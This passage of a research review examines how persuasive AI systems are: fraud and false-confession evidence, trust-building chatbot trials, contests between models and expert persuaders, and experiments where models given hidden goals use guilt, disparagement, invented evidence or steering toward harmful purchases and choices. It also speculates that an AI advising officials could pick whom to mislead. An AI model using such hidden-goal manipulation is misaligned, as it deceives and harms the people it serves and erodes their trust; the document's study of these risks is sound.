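| Reply | 20,000 | 5% |
| Pass the fraudster's screening | 2,000 | 50% |

The fraudster succeeds with half the people who reach the last stage, but only after abandoning everyone who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to answer. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they dropped such people early because building trust takes so much work. If the fraudster had to defraud one particular person, chosen in advance without regard to how easy they seemed to defraud, the attempt would fail 999 times in 1,000.

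Persistence may or may not help, depending on whether everyone is occasionally susceptible or only a few people are. If everyone had an independent 0.1% chance of giving in at each attempt, a thousand attempts on the same person would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). If instead one person in a thousand is susceptible and the rest never give in, a thousand attempts on a randomly chosen person would still fail 99.9% of the time. The reality is probably between these two cases, since a usually cautious person may be less so after a bereavement or a divorce.

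The fraud figures therefore show that trust can lead some people to ruinous decisions, but not that a fraudster could do this to a given politician. An AI that advised thousands of officials would be in a better position than a fraudster, because it could choose whom to mislead and when. As the 2026 post points out, the AI might need to succeed only occasionally, while the people it advises would have to be on guard all the time.

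### False confessions

Police choose suspects mainly because they think them guilty, and rarely because they seem easy to persuade. Interrogation is therefore a closer test of whether a speaker can change one chosen person's decision. The stakes can be high, since an innocent suspect who confesses to murder can spend decades in prison. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13% of the more than 3,600 people in an American register of exonerations had confessed, as had 23% of those in homicide cases. These figures cover only people who were wrongly convicted and later cleared. Nobody knows what proportion of all innocent suspects confess.

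Time and isolation seem to matter. An ordinary interrogation lasts between half an hour and two hours. The interrogations behind 47 proven false confessions, all those whose length researchers could find, averaged 16.3 hours, including breaks. Part of the difference may arise because police question suspects for longer when they hold out. But exhaustion also appears to have its own effect. In one experiment, people kept awake all night were more likely to sign a false confession than people who had slept.

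A suspect in custody depends on the interrogator for rest, a phone call and news of the case. American police can legally lie to suspects about the evidence. Marty Tankleff was 17 when he found his parents bleeding and unconscious. His father never regained consciousness, but after Tankleff had denied the attack for hours, a detective told him that his father had woken up and named him as the attacker. Tankleff confessed, and it took 18 years for a court to clear him. The detective could use Tankleff's trust in his father instead of having to earn it himself.

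Many people who confess falsely know that they are innocent and only want the questioning to stop. Others come to doubt their own memory. In 1973 Peter Reilly, aged 18, found his mother dead. Interrogators told him that he had failed a lie-detector test and that the test was infallible. After some hours he concluded that he must have killed her, and he described doing it.

Kassin and Kiechel tested the effect of false evidence in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996). They accused participants of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. All were innocent and at first denied it. The experimenters then asked them to sign a confession. When an accomplice claimed to have seen the participant press the key, 94% signed, compared with 48% otherwise. Some participants came to believe that they had done it.

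Pressing a wrong key is easy to do by mistake and minor to admit, which helps explain why nearly half signed even without a witness. Researchers later found the same effect when confessing would cost participants money, and when participants were accused of cheating. Kassin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which false evidence multiplied the odds of a false confession by 2.88 compared with direct questioning. At that ratio, if 10% of innocent people would confess under direct questioning, about 24% would confess when presented with false evidence.

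These experiments do not fit the trust view perfectly. The witness was a stranger and the exchange was short, so participants had no long relationship with anyone who accused them. They could not check the claim and had no reason to suspect a lie, which supporters of the information view might also use to explain the result. Real interrogation involves coercion too, because the suspect can't go home, whereas the politician could ignore her AI for an afternoon.

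Trust in institutions may also put innocent suspects at risk. In a mock theft experiment, 81% of innocent participants gave up their right to silence and a lawyer, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants said they did so because they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide. In other experiments, innocent people confessed more readily when told there was a recording that could be checked later. They apparently expected it to clear them, so signing a confession seemed less dangerous.

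### Language models that build trust over a week

Gressel and colleagues also compared how well a language model and people build trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers and the human partners persuaded 18% (about ten people and four people). Volunteers also gave the AI higher scores for overall trust (p = 0.007, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely if the two were equally trusted). They sent the AI at least 70% of their messages, and several described it as caring or a good listener.

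The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so the result does not show that an AI would outperform a professional fraudster. The two partners also recommended different apps, for different reasons, and some volunteers may just have preferred one app. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so the experiment could not measure whether an AI can hold the attention of someone who is free to stop replying.

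Installing an app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. But the experiment is evidence that an AI can seem warm enough, for long enough, to gain people's trust and then get them to do what it asks. It used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

### Long chatbot conversations and delusional beliefs

Journalists have described people who became convinced during long exchanges with a chatbot that it was conscious, or that they had made a great discovery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined the chat logs of 19 such users, which contained about 391,000 messages, or more than 20,000 per person on average. Nine logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Two users felt they had to report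 their discoveries to authorities such as scientific institutions or the media.

These are case reports. The study included these users because something had gone wrong, so it can't show how common such delusions are among chatbot users. Measuring that would require a sample of ordinary users. To test whether heavy use contributes to delusions, researchers would also have to compare heavy users with similar people who use chatbots less, because someone who is already becoming delusional may talk to a chatbot more.

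*DelusionEval* (2026) measures how chatbots behave. It tested current models on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported such experiences. The models still showed behaviours associated with delusional spirals. The test doesn't measure how often users who encounter these behaviours come to believe something false.

Nothing in these studies indicates that anyone set out to convince the users of a particular theory, so the cases are weak evidence that an AI could lead someone to a conclusion chosen in advance. *Risks from AI persuasion* makes a similar point about delusions that result from brain damage, and suggests that producing one specific belief would be much harder than producing just any delusion. But it also raises the possibility that misplaced trust might be easier to induce than most beliefs. An AI that gained such trust would not have to argue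 for each conclusion separately, because the user would already be inclined to accept what it told them.

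## Whether a more capable speaker persuades more

A stranger cannot rely on trust built up over months, so any advantage has to come from the conversation itself. A competent argument may already achieve most of what any argument can, in which case a speaker far more capable than the best human persuaders would be only slightly more persuasive. Researchers have looked for such a limit mainly by comparing AI systems with people.

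### Early contests between AI and people

The first large experiments suggested that persuasiveness levels off as language models get larger. In a 2025 study described by Bocconi University, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed nearly 26,000 Americans short messages about policy issues, written by people or by 24 language models of very different sizes. An AI message moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points on average, about as much as a human one. The largest models did only slightly better than models a tenth of their size, and this difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for whether a message was coherent and on topic. They estimated that making the largest models ten times bigger would add less than one percentage point. But a 200-word message gives a speaker little chance to show ability, because the speaker cannot respond to the reader's objections.

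Debates gave a less clear result. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, GPT-4 performed about as well as human debaters when it had no personal information about its opponent. The odds of higher agreement were an estimated 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, but the confidence interval ran from −16.2% to 77.3%. The researchers had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, which later results suggest was a serious handicap.

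In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), participants earned money for correct answers in a ten-question quiz. Human persuaders earned money when participants chose an assigned answer, which was often wrong. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. When a persuader argued for the wrong answer, accuracy was 62.4% with a human and 55.1% with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude was also slightly better than human persuaders at steering people to the right answer. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not clearly more persuasive than humans overall, although it did better than them when arguing for wrong answers.

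Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly one point of that lead with each question, mostly because people became less willing to follow it to wrong answers. After participants confidently rejected one of Claude's false arguments, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Rejecting a human's false argument made no clear difference. Participants weren't randomly assigned to see through an argument, so some of this may be because those who did were more sceptical to begin with. Still, the pattern suggests that a persuasive speaker can quickly lose an advantage when listeners can catch its errors.

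*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that language models and humans were about equally persuasive. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in AI's favour, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The results varied much more than chance would explain, so this average is a poor guide to any particular comparison. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single written message. The search for studies ended in May 2025, before researchers had tested the strongest models against expert persuaders.

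### The 2026 contest with expert persuaders

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far, with four experiments covering 18,978 typed conversations and 6,923 listeners. In the first three experiments, listeners discussed one of ten UK policy positions with a partner for two to ten turns, without being told whether the partner was human. The AI was instructed to focus on facts and evidence, the strategy that had worked best in the 2025 study.

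The human persuaders were skilled and had strong financial incentives. The researchers found talented amateurs by holding a four-round tournament for 1,154 survey workers and inviting roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten positions, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. The four best persuaders in each of these three groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also earned bonuses that averaged more than £8 per conversation.

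| Human persuaders | Number | Hourly pay | Preparation | Shift in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | £12 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | £24 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | £30 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | £140 | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

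The AI systems moved agreement by about 13 points and persuaded 48% of people who were initially opposed, compared with at most 34% for any human group. AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the human average hid a few gifted individuals who could match the AI. The highest of their 318 estimates of individual ability in the first two experiments was 9.9 points, four below the AI. These estimates are rough because survey workers held only about eight conversations each and debaters about 18. The statistical method also pulls each estimate towards the average for the person's group. Without that adjustment, three people appeared to beat the AI by a statistically significant margin, but chance alone would have produced about 16 such cases if everyone had equalled the AI. The contest included no experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians,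 and its results cannot rule out an extremely rare person who could match the AI.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

The researchers next tried to narrow the AI's lead over the human debaters. They brought back 43 of the debaters for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. Debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had moved the listener. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old conversation.

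After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, but their effect on listeners rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. Coached debaters moved agreement by 9.7 points, the most of any human group but 4.1 points less than the AI in the same experiment.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. Debaters had taken about a minute and a half to write replies averaging 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. The researchers therefore made some of the AI systems wait about 92 seconds and write messages roughly as long as the debaters'. Under these limits, the AI and the coached debaters were equally persuasive, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

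The AI kept none of its lead when limited to short messages, which suggests that it had not won through a better understanding of psychology or better phrasing. The limits barely changed the length of its conversations. Listeners stayed for 6.4 turns on average, compared with 6.5 for the unrestricted AI and 4.7 for the coached debaters. At those averages, the restricted AI wrote about 350 words per conversation and the coached debaters about 280, so the AI seems to have been no more persuasive per word than the debaters.

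The test doesn't separate speed from length, because the researchers restricted both together. A 92-second wait might bore listeners as well as limit what they learn. Listeners who talked to the restricted AI rated its arguments, and how much they had learned, about 12 points lower on 100-point scales. They also rated their enjoyment of the conversation and how understood they felt six to seven points lower. The restricted AI was probably less persuasive mainly because it gave less information, but that was not the only change.

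### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's lead to claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in one conversation. The unrestricted AI made about 37 and the restricted AI about 12. Across the 13 groups of conversations, claim density was strongly related to persuasion. This relationship also held among the human groups alone, so it does not just reflect a difference between people and machines. Claim density predicted persuasion better than word count did. AI's lead was also larger among listeners who knew less about the issue, who presumably had more to learn.

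Liu and colleagues had suggested a different explanation, that Claude may have won the quiz by sounding certain. It used more "maximisers", words such as "completely" and "totally", and these partly accounted for its advantage. The 2026 contest gives this idea little support, because AI used fewer maximisers than the human persuaders, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead.

Other figures suggest that the number of claims isn't the whole explanation. A rise of 1.6 claims, or 54%, means the coached debaters made only four or five claims per conversation. The restricted AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. When the AI went from 12 claims to 37, its effect rose by 4.2 points. If the same relationship held across all persuaders, the restricted AI should have beaten the coached debaters by more than three points. Each of the debaters' claims may have had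 more effect, perhaps because they chose better ones.

The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point rise in persuasion. Reward modelling, which was used to choose the most promising of several replies, added only 1.15 claims per conversation in the open models. At 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point of the 2.32-point gain from the method. Most of the gain must have come from something other than the number of claims, such as their relevance to the listener's doubts.

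Neither study randomly assigned the number of claims. Persuaders who make many claims may also know the subject better or answer objections more fully, and either could explain why they persuade more. Even if the claims are the cause, the correlation does not show whether listeners weighed them or were impressed by their number. The difference matters for high-stakes decisions because someone who examines the claims closely should be less swayed by their number alone.

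### A contest for real donations

Unlike changing an attitude, donating costs the listener money. In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments.

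The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 percentage points of the bonus, or nearly 7p, compared with a conversation about something else. The AI raised it by 21.3 points, more than three times as much. (Clark, in *Import AI 462*, gives the AI's lead as 10.8 points rather than 14.7, a figure from the paper's first version.) Much of the difference was in the size of the gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, while the average gift among those who gave was 12.9 points higher. Many of these people might have given something anyway, and the AI persuaded them to give more.

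The researchers instructed the AI to explain what a donation achieves in practice, because facts about an issue had not worked well for prompting action. In the second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that an instruction to supply such facts was among the best for changing attitudes and the worst for obtaining signatures. In the same experiment, the versions of the AI that people said they learned more from also changed attitudes more (r = 0.85), but they did not obtain more signatures (r = −0.16). There were too few versions to be sure, but claim density may explain changes of opinion much better than actions.

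Listeners rated the AI higher than the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including argument strength and empathy. Because the AI scored higher on all of them, the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, so they are weak evidence about which technique worked.

Hackenburg and colleagues note several limits to their results. The listeners were paid volunteers, and people who would avoid such a conversation might respond differently. All the persuaders were strangers, and giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice. It is also hard to infer much about face-to-face persuasion from the results, because the debaters typed about 34 words a minute, including thinking time, while people usually speak at around 150. A debater in the same room could therefore deliver information several times faster, and could also use tone of voice and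 personal presence. An AI that spoke would lose much of its speed advantage, because a listener can follow only so many words a minute. However, Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier studies in which video made political messages only slightly more persuasive than text, so human persuaders might gain less from meeting people than this comparison suggests.

### Whether knowing the listener helps

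A very capable speaker might also gain an advantage by working out what persuades each person. Early studies of personalisation seemed to support this. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) asked ChatGPT and its predecessor to write advertisements and political appeals for people with particular traits, such as an iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic". In most tests, extraverted people preferred the advertisements written for extraverts. In a test where people saw several advertisements, those who scored one standard deviation higher on extraversion were willing to pay about $33 more for the phone in the one written for extraverts.

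Most of these tests measured whether people found a message persuasive, not whether it persuaded them. In the strictest test, 320 people each saw only one version of each message. They still rated matching messages as more persuasive, but they were not clearly willing to pay more for the phone or donate more to the politician. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) describes a similar result from an earlier study, in which matching a system's style to the user's personality improved people's opinion of the system without making it more persuasive.

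The most striking evidence for personalisation came from the GPT-4 debates, but a correction has weakened it. The original paper reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive when it knew its opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found an error in that calculation. Personal information raised the odds of higher agreement by an estimated 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to 127.6%, so the benefit could be large or absent. Human debaters did no better with the same information than without it.

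Studies designed to compare tailored and generic messages directly have found less benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write messages for individual Americans using up to nine facts about them. These messages moved opinion by 4.83 points, compared with 6.20 for a generic message, a difference that could be due to chance. Using more facts did not help, and on two of the four issues the tailored message was clearly worse. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may have relied on stereotypes, or that the best argument for a policy usually depends little on who is reading it.

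Messages tailored to a wrong guess about the listener seem to persuade less than generic ones. When Hackenburg and Margetts deliberately tailored messages to the wrong characteristics, the effect was 3.12 points, half that of the generic message. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals aimed at the wrong kind of person consistently did worse than generic ones, while correctly personalised appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one of the two studies. A speaker who relies on a profile therefore risks losing more if it is wrong than they would gain if it were right.

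The most precise estimate of the gain from personalisation is still 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. That is less than a tenth of AI's lead over the elite debaters. Knowing the listener might still help more in some cases. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) expect better models or methods to find some benefit, and they reject the conclusion that their own result rules out a large one.

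Listeners also reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, even to a speaker who has no profile of them. The models in the control condition could respond to whatever people told them, so the experiment measured only the value of knowing some of that information in advance. Responding to a person's stated reasons may matter much more. In the experiments on newly formed conspiracy theories, an AI that could answer the participant's own theory did much better than a list of the known facts.

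None of these studies tested the kind of knowledge a spouse or longtime adviser has. A doctor who knew only the age, gender and politics of the daughter at the hospital would have almost no idea why she hesitates. If she had once promised her mother to try everything, a speaker who knew of the promise could address it directly, perhaps by asking what her mother would have wanted in this situation. An AI with access to years of her messages might know about the promise. Researchers have not measured how much such knowledge would add to a speaker's persuasiveness.

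### How much room is left above human persuaders

In the 2026 contest, the AI moved people about 40% further than the coached debaters, the best human persuaders tested. It is less clear whether more capable systems would widen the gap further. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model, but this average included many small models. Among the models that companies had trained for public use, persuasion was not reliably related to size. A version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both were probably much larger.

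Training for persuasion can also substitute for general ability. With reward modelling, a small open model that can run on an ordinary computer went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the earlier version of GPT-4o. A speaker's general intelligence therefore doesn't reliably predict how persuasive it is. The contest tested no model released after May 2026, so we can't tell from it whether later systems have found a better method.

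If AI's advantage comes mainly from volume, it may be close to a limit set by how much people can and will read. At 294 words a message, an average conversation contained about 1,900 words of AI text, which takes most adults around eight minutes to read. Suppose tripling the number of claims again, from 37 to about 114, would add another 4.2 points. At the same number of words per claim, the listener would have to read nearly 6,000 words, which would take about 25 minutes. Writing faster would not help an AI that already answers in under a second, so a more persuasive system would need to choose better arguments or hold people's attention for longer. Results from reward modelling suggest that choosing better replies can help, but the method did little for the commercial models.

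These calculations apply to short conversations between strangers, so they do not show what a system could achieve with someone who talked to it every day. In those short conversations, AI outperformed experts by supplying more information than they could type. But more than half of the people who initially opposed the policy still did not support it after talking to the AI.

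## Whether manipulative tactics work better than honest argument

A persuader who lacks good arguments might instead appeal to guilt or fear, or conceal a motive. If such tactics work much better than honest argument, contests between persuaders who rely on facts underestimate what an unscrupulous speaker could achieve. Researchers who want to test this must first decide which tactics are manipulative, and philosophers disagree about that.

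### Four accounts of manipulation

In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as deliberate hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how someone makes decisions. They call an influence hidden if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it by thinking about what was affecting them.

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers only influences that work without any thought, as people once imagined subliminal advertising did. A looser version covers any influence other than giving reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this seems to include too much, since it would make anyone who dresses smartly for a job interview a manipulator.

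The philosopher Robert Noggle thinks that manipulators get people to make a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something unimportant. In the 2025 version of his theory, it can also be giving in to pressure against one's better judgement.

Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it shows the listener a good reason. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk now calls this indifference, because "careless" made people think of laziness, and many manipulators plan thoroughly.

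These accounts give different verdicts on three common tactics:

- A father thinks New York is dangerous and doesn't want his adult daughter, Janice, to go there on holiday. He keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels very guilty and cancels the trip.
- A doctor tells the daughter of the woman in a coma that resuscitation might make her mother suffer more. He leaves out that it might also prolong her mother's life slightly.
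- A surgeon who wants a patient to have an operation says that 90% of patients survive it, not that 10% die.

| Is it manipulation? | Open appeal to guilt | True but one-sided facts | Survival rate instead of death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Only if the omission is hard to discover | Yes |
| Bypassing reason (looser version) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Causing a mistake | Only if her guilt is excessive or she acts against her better judgement | Only if it leaves a distorted picture | Unclear |
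| Indifference to reasons | Depends on why the father said it | Depends on why the doctor chose that fact | Depends on why the surgeon chose that figure |

Susser and colleagues suspect that an open guilt trip is usually a failed attempt at a hidden one, and argue that people can allow for an influence once they recognise it. Klenk thinks Janice's story refutes their definition of manipulation, because she recognised her father's guilt trip and it still worked. Under Noggle's original 1996 account, an influence is manipulative if the speaker regards the resulting emotion as inappropriate. Janice's father sincerely believes that she ought to feel guilty, so by that account he would not be manipulating her. Other philosophers apply an objective standard, under which he would be manipulating her if her guilt was out of proportion.

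Even on the looser test, the doctor's omission doesn't bypass the daughter's reason, because he gives her a true and relevant reason. She could learn the missing fact by asking one question, but she may not know to ask. On Klenk's account, the doctor isn't manipulating her if he mentions suffering because he thinks it matters most, but he is if he would have mentioned whichever fact got the form signed, even if he says the same words.

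Noggle's theory has difficulty with the survival-rate example. The patient ends up with a true belief, and nobody has established how hopeful a person should be about a 90% chance, so it is hard to say which wording causes the mistake. Some people defend the surgeon on the grounds that he has to quote one figure or the other, or at least put one first. The encyclopedia replies that some influence being unavoidable doesn't make all influence acceptable, just as unavoidable bumping on a crowded train doesn't entitle a passenger to push a rival out of the door.

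Klenk's account and the hidden-influence account both depend on what the speaker intends, which a transcript may not reveal. In experiments with AI, researchers write the instructions, so they know what goal the AI has. They can also count phrases that manipulators often use. Neither method settles the philosophical question of what counts as manipulation, and the law may define it differently, for example by requiring significant harm.

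### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues reported the largest test so far of whether manipulative tactics help an AI. They ran nine experiments, one on each of three subjects in each of three countries, with 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India. The AI was Gemini 3 Pro. In each experiment they randomly divided participants into three groups of similar size:

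- One group talked to an AI with a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Another talked to an AI with the same hidden goal but no instruction to use the tactics. Its instructions told it not to deceive people or invent information.
- A control group read one-sided information cards.

Conversations lasted at least five exchanges. Afterwards, participants could take two actions, one of which cost money.

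| Subject | Choice | Action without payment | Action with payment (US version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Support or oppose a policy, such as live facial recognition by local police | Sign a petition | Donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaigning group |
| Finance | Divide an imaginary $1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one | Ask to see a financial adviser | Invest some of a $1 bonus, which might double or halve |
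| Health | Choose between two supplements, one more effective but with more side effects | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up some of a bonus for a trial supply |

The campaigning groups, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants learned this only at the end, so they chose as though real money was at stake. In finance and health, they paid for their final choice. Someone who had rejected the AI's advice could therefore still pay, which makes these payments a poor measure of whether people followed the AI's advice.

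Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the participant began on the AI's side, or exactly at 50, and moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted a belief as flipped if the participant began on the other side and crossed 50, so a move from 49 to 51 counted as a flip but a move from 5 to 45 did not.

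The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference between the two AI groups.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal plus tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
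| **Finance** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49%* |
| Belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Invested | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| **Health** | | | |
| Belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59%* |
| Belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Akbulut and colleagues had another language model check every reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, disparaging other groups, sowing doubt about the people and institutions around the listener, making listeners doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Instructing the AI to manipulate raised the share of its replies with at least one tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%. If replies were independent of each other, a conversation with five replies would include at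 least one tactic 84% of the time with the instruction and 37% without it.

Yet the two AIs had almost the same effect on policy views, and their effects on signatures and donations did not clearly differ. Across the three subjects, nine of the 12 comparisons between the two AIs showed no clear difference. This suggests that most of the AI's influence came from something other than the tactics, such as ordinary argument. The 2025 British experiment also suggests this, because an instruction to use facts worked better than psychological strategies.

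The tactics could still have a small benefit. The AI told to manipulate did at least slightly better on all 12 outcomes, although these aren't independent, because the same people contributed to several of them. For strengthened policy beliefs, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 4 percentage points worse to 6 points better. About 70% of the AI's policy replies used none of the eight tactics, so an AI that used them more often might have had a different effect.

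The counts of tactics are also approximate, because the language model that did the checking was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones.

### The exceptions in finance and health

The instruction to manipulate made a clear difference to three outcomes. It strengthened more beliefs in finance, and both strengthened and flipped more beliefs in health. But the researchers counted tactics only in policy conversations, so nobody knows how much the instruction changed the AI's behaviour in finance and health, where it seemed to help.

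On health, part of the gap arose because the AI that wasn't told to manipulate did badly. It strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did, and may also have flipped fewer. Participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for the AI that was told to manipulate. On policy, both AIs scored 4.3 or 4.4. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety restrictions on medical topics may have made Gemini keep to the information in its instructions, making the conversation dull. Telling the AI to manipulate may have helped partly by making it livelier.

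The cards were also unusually persuasive in health, where they took the form of reviews from a focus group. In finance, where they presented investment analysts' arguments, they strengthened only 17% of beliefs. The AI's larger lead over the cards in finance may therefore be due to weaker cards as well as a more persuasive AI.

Indian participants also differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, for example, they were more willing to act or pay, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. These comparisons include the people who read cards, so they measure how each population responded to the whole exercise, not how easily an AI could manipulate it.

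### Which tactics accompanied changes of mind

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed their minds more often in conversations that contained a particular tactic. People were less likely to move towards the AI's position, or act on it, when the AI had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the AI had disparaged other groups or sown doubt about the people and institutions around them, such as the news media.

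The AI chose its tactics during the conversation, so the results don't show that guilt backfires or that disparagement works. It may have used guilt mainly with people who were already resisting. Suppose guilt has no effect on anyone, and 20% of stubborn people change their minds compared with 60% of open-minded people. If the AI used guilt only with the stubborn people, guilt would still appear to backfire.

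| | Heard an appeal to guilt | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Stubborn people | 60 | 40 |
| Open-minded people | 20 | 80 |
| Number who change their minds | 24 | 56 |
| Share who change their minds | 30% | 47% |

Guilt appears to reduce persuasion even though it has no effect. Disparagement could likewise appear to increase persuasion without having any effect, because someone who complains about journalists gives the AI an opening to attack the media and may already be close to agreeing with the AI. The topic could also create this appearance, since policies that offer an obvious group to blame may be easier to argue for anyway.

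The researchers tested many combinations of tactic and outcome without correcting for the number of tests, so some of the links may be chance. To measure the effect of each tactic, they would have to assign it at random, for example by telling the AI to appeal to guilt in a randomly chosen half of the conversations, whatever the listener said.

### An AI that recommends bad choices

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI with a more harmful purpose. In the study, 233 people discussed hypothetical problems with GPT-4o. Half had shopping decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and half had emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict with a close friend.

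Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful fitness trackers were a suspiciously cheap one that might not exist, an over-budget one with unnecessary features, and one with a low price but an expensive subscription. The harmful responses to the friend were avoiding the problem, venting anger and taking all the blame. Participants rated every option before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

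One group talked to an AI that tried to help them. A second group talked to an AI with a hidden goal. Its instructions offered it 100 points if the user came to prefer one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the good one. A third group talked to an AI with the same goal and a list of 11 manipulative tactics, including flattery, guilt trips and invented evidence.

| Change in preferred option | Helpful AI | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal plus tactics |
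|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: moved towards the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: moved towards the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different shopping figures for harmful switches, 35.8% with the helpful AI and 62.3% with the hidden goal alone. Some of the people who switched to a harmful option had initially preferred another harmful option. The percentages are also of choices, and each person made three, so the 114 shopping choices in each hidden-goal group came from only 38 people. The exact size of the gaps is therefore uncertain, but gaps of around 30 points are unlikely to be due to chance.

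Giving the AI a list of tactics did not measurably increase the number of harmful switches. Tactics may still work, because the AI without the list could also use them and was instructed to consider the user's emotions and vulnerabilities before choosing a strategy. Sabour and colleagues reported how often tactics occurred only for the AI with the list. That AI mostly chose pleasant ones. It associated an option with good feelings in 30% of its shopping replies and 46% of its emotional ones, and used guilt in 5% or fewer.

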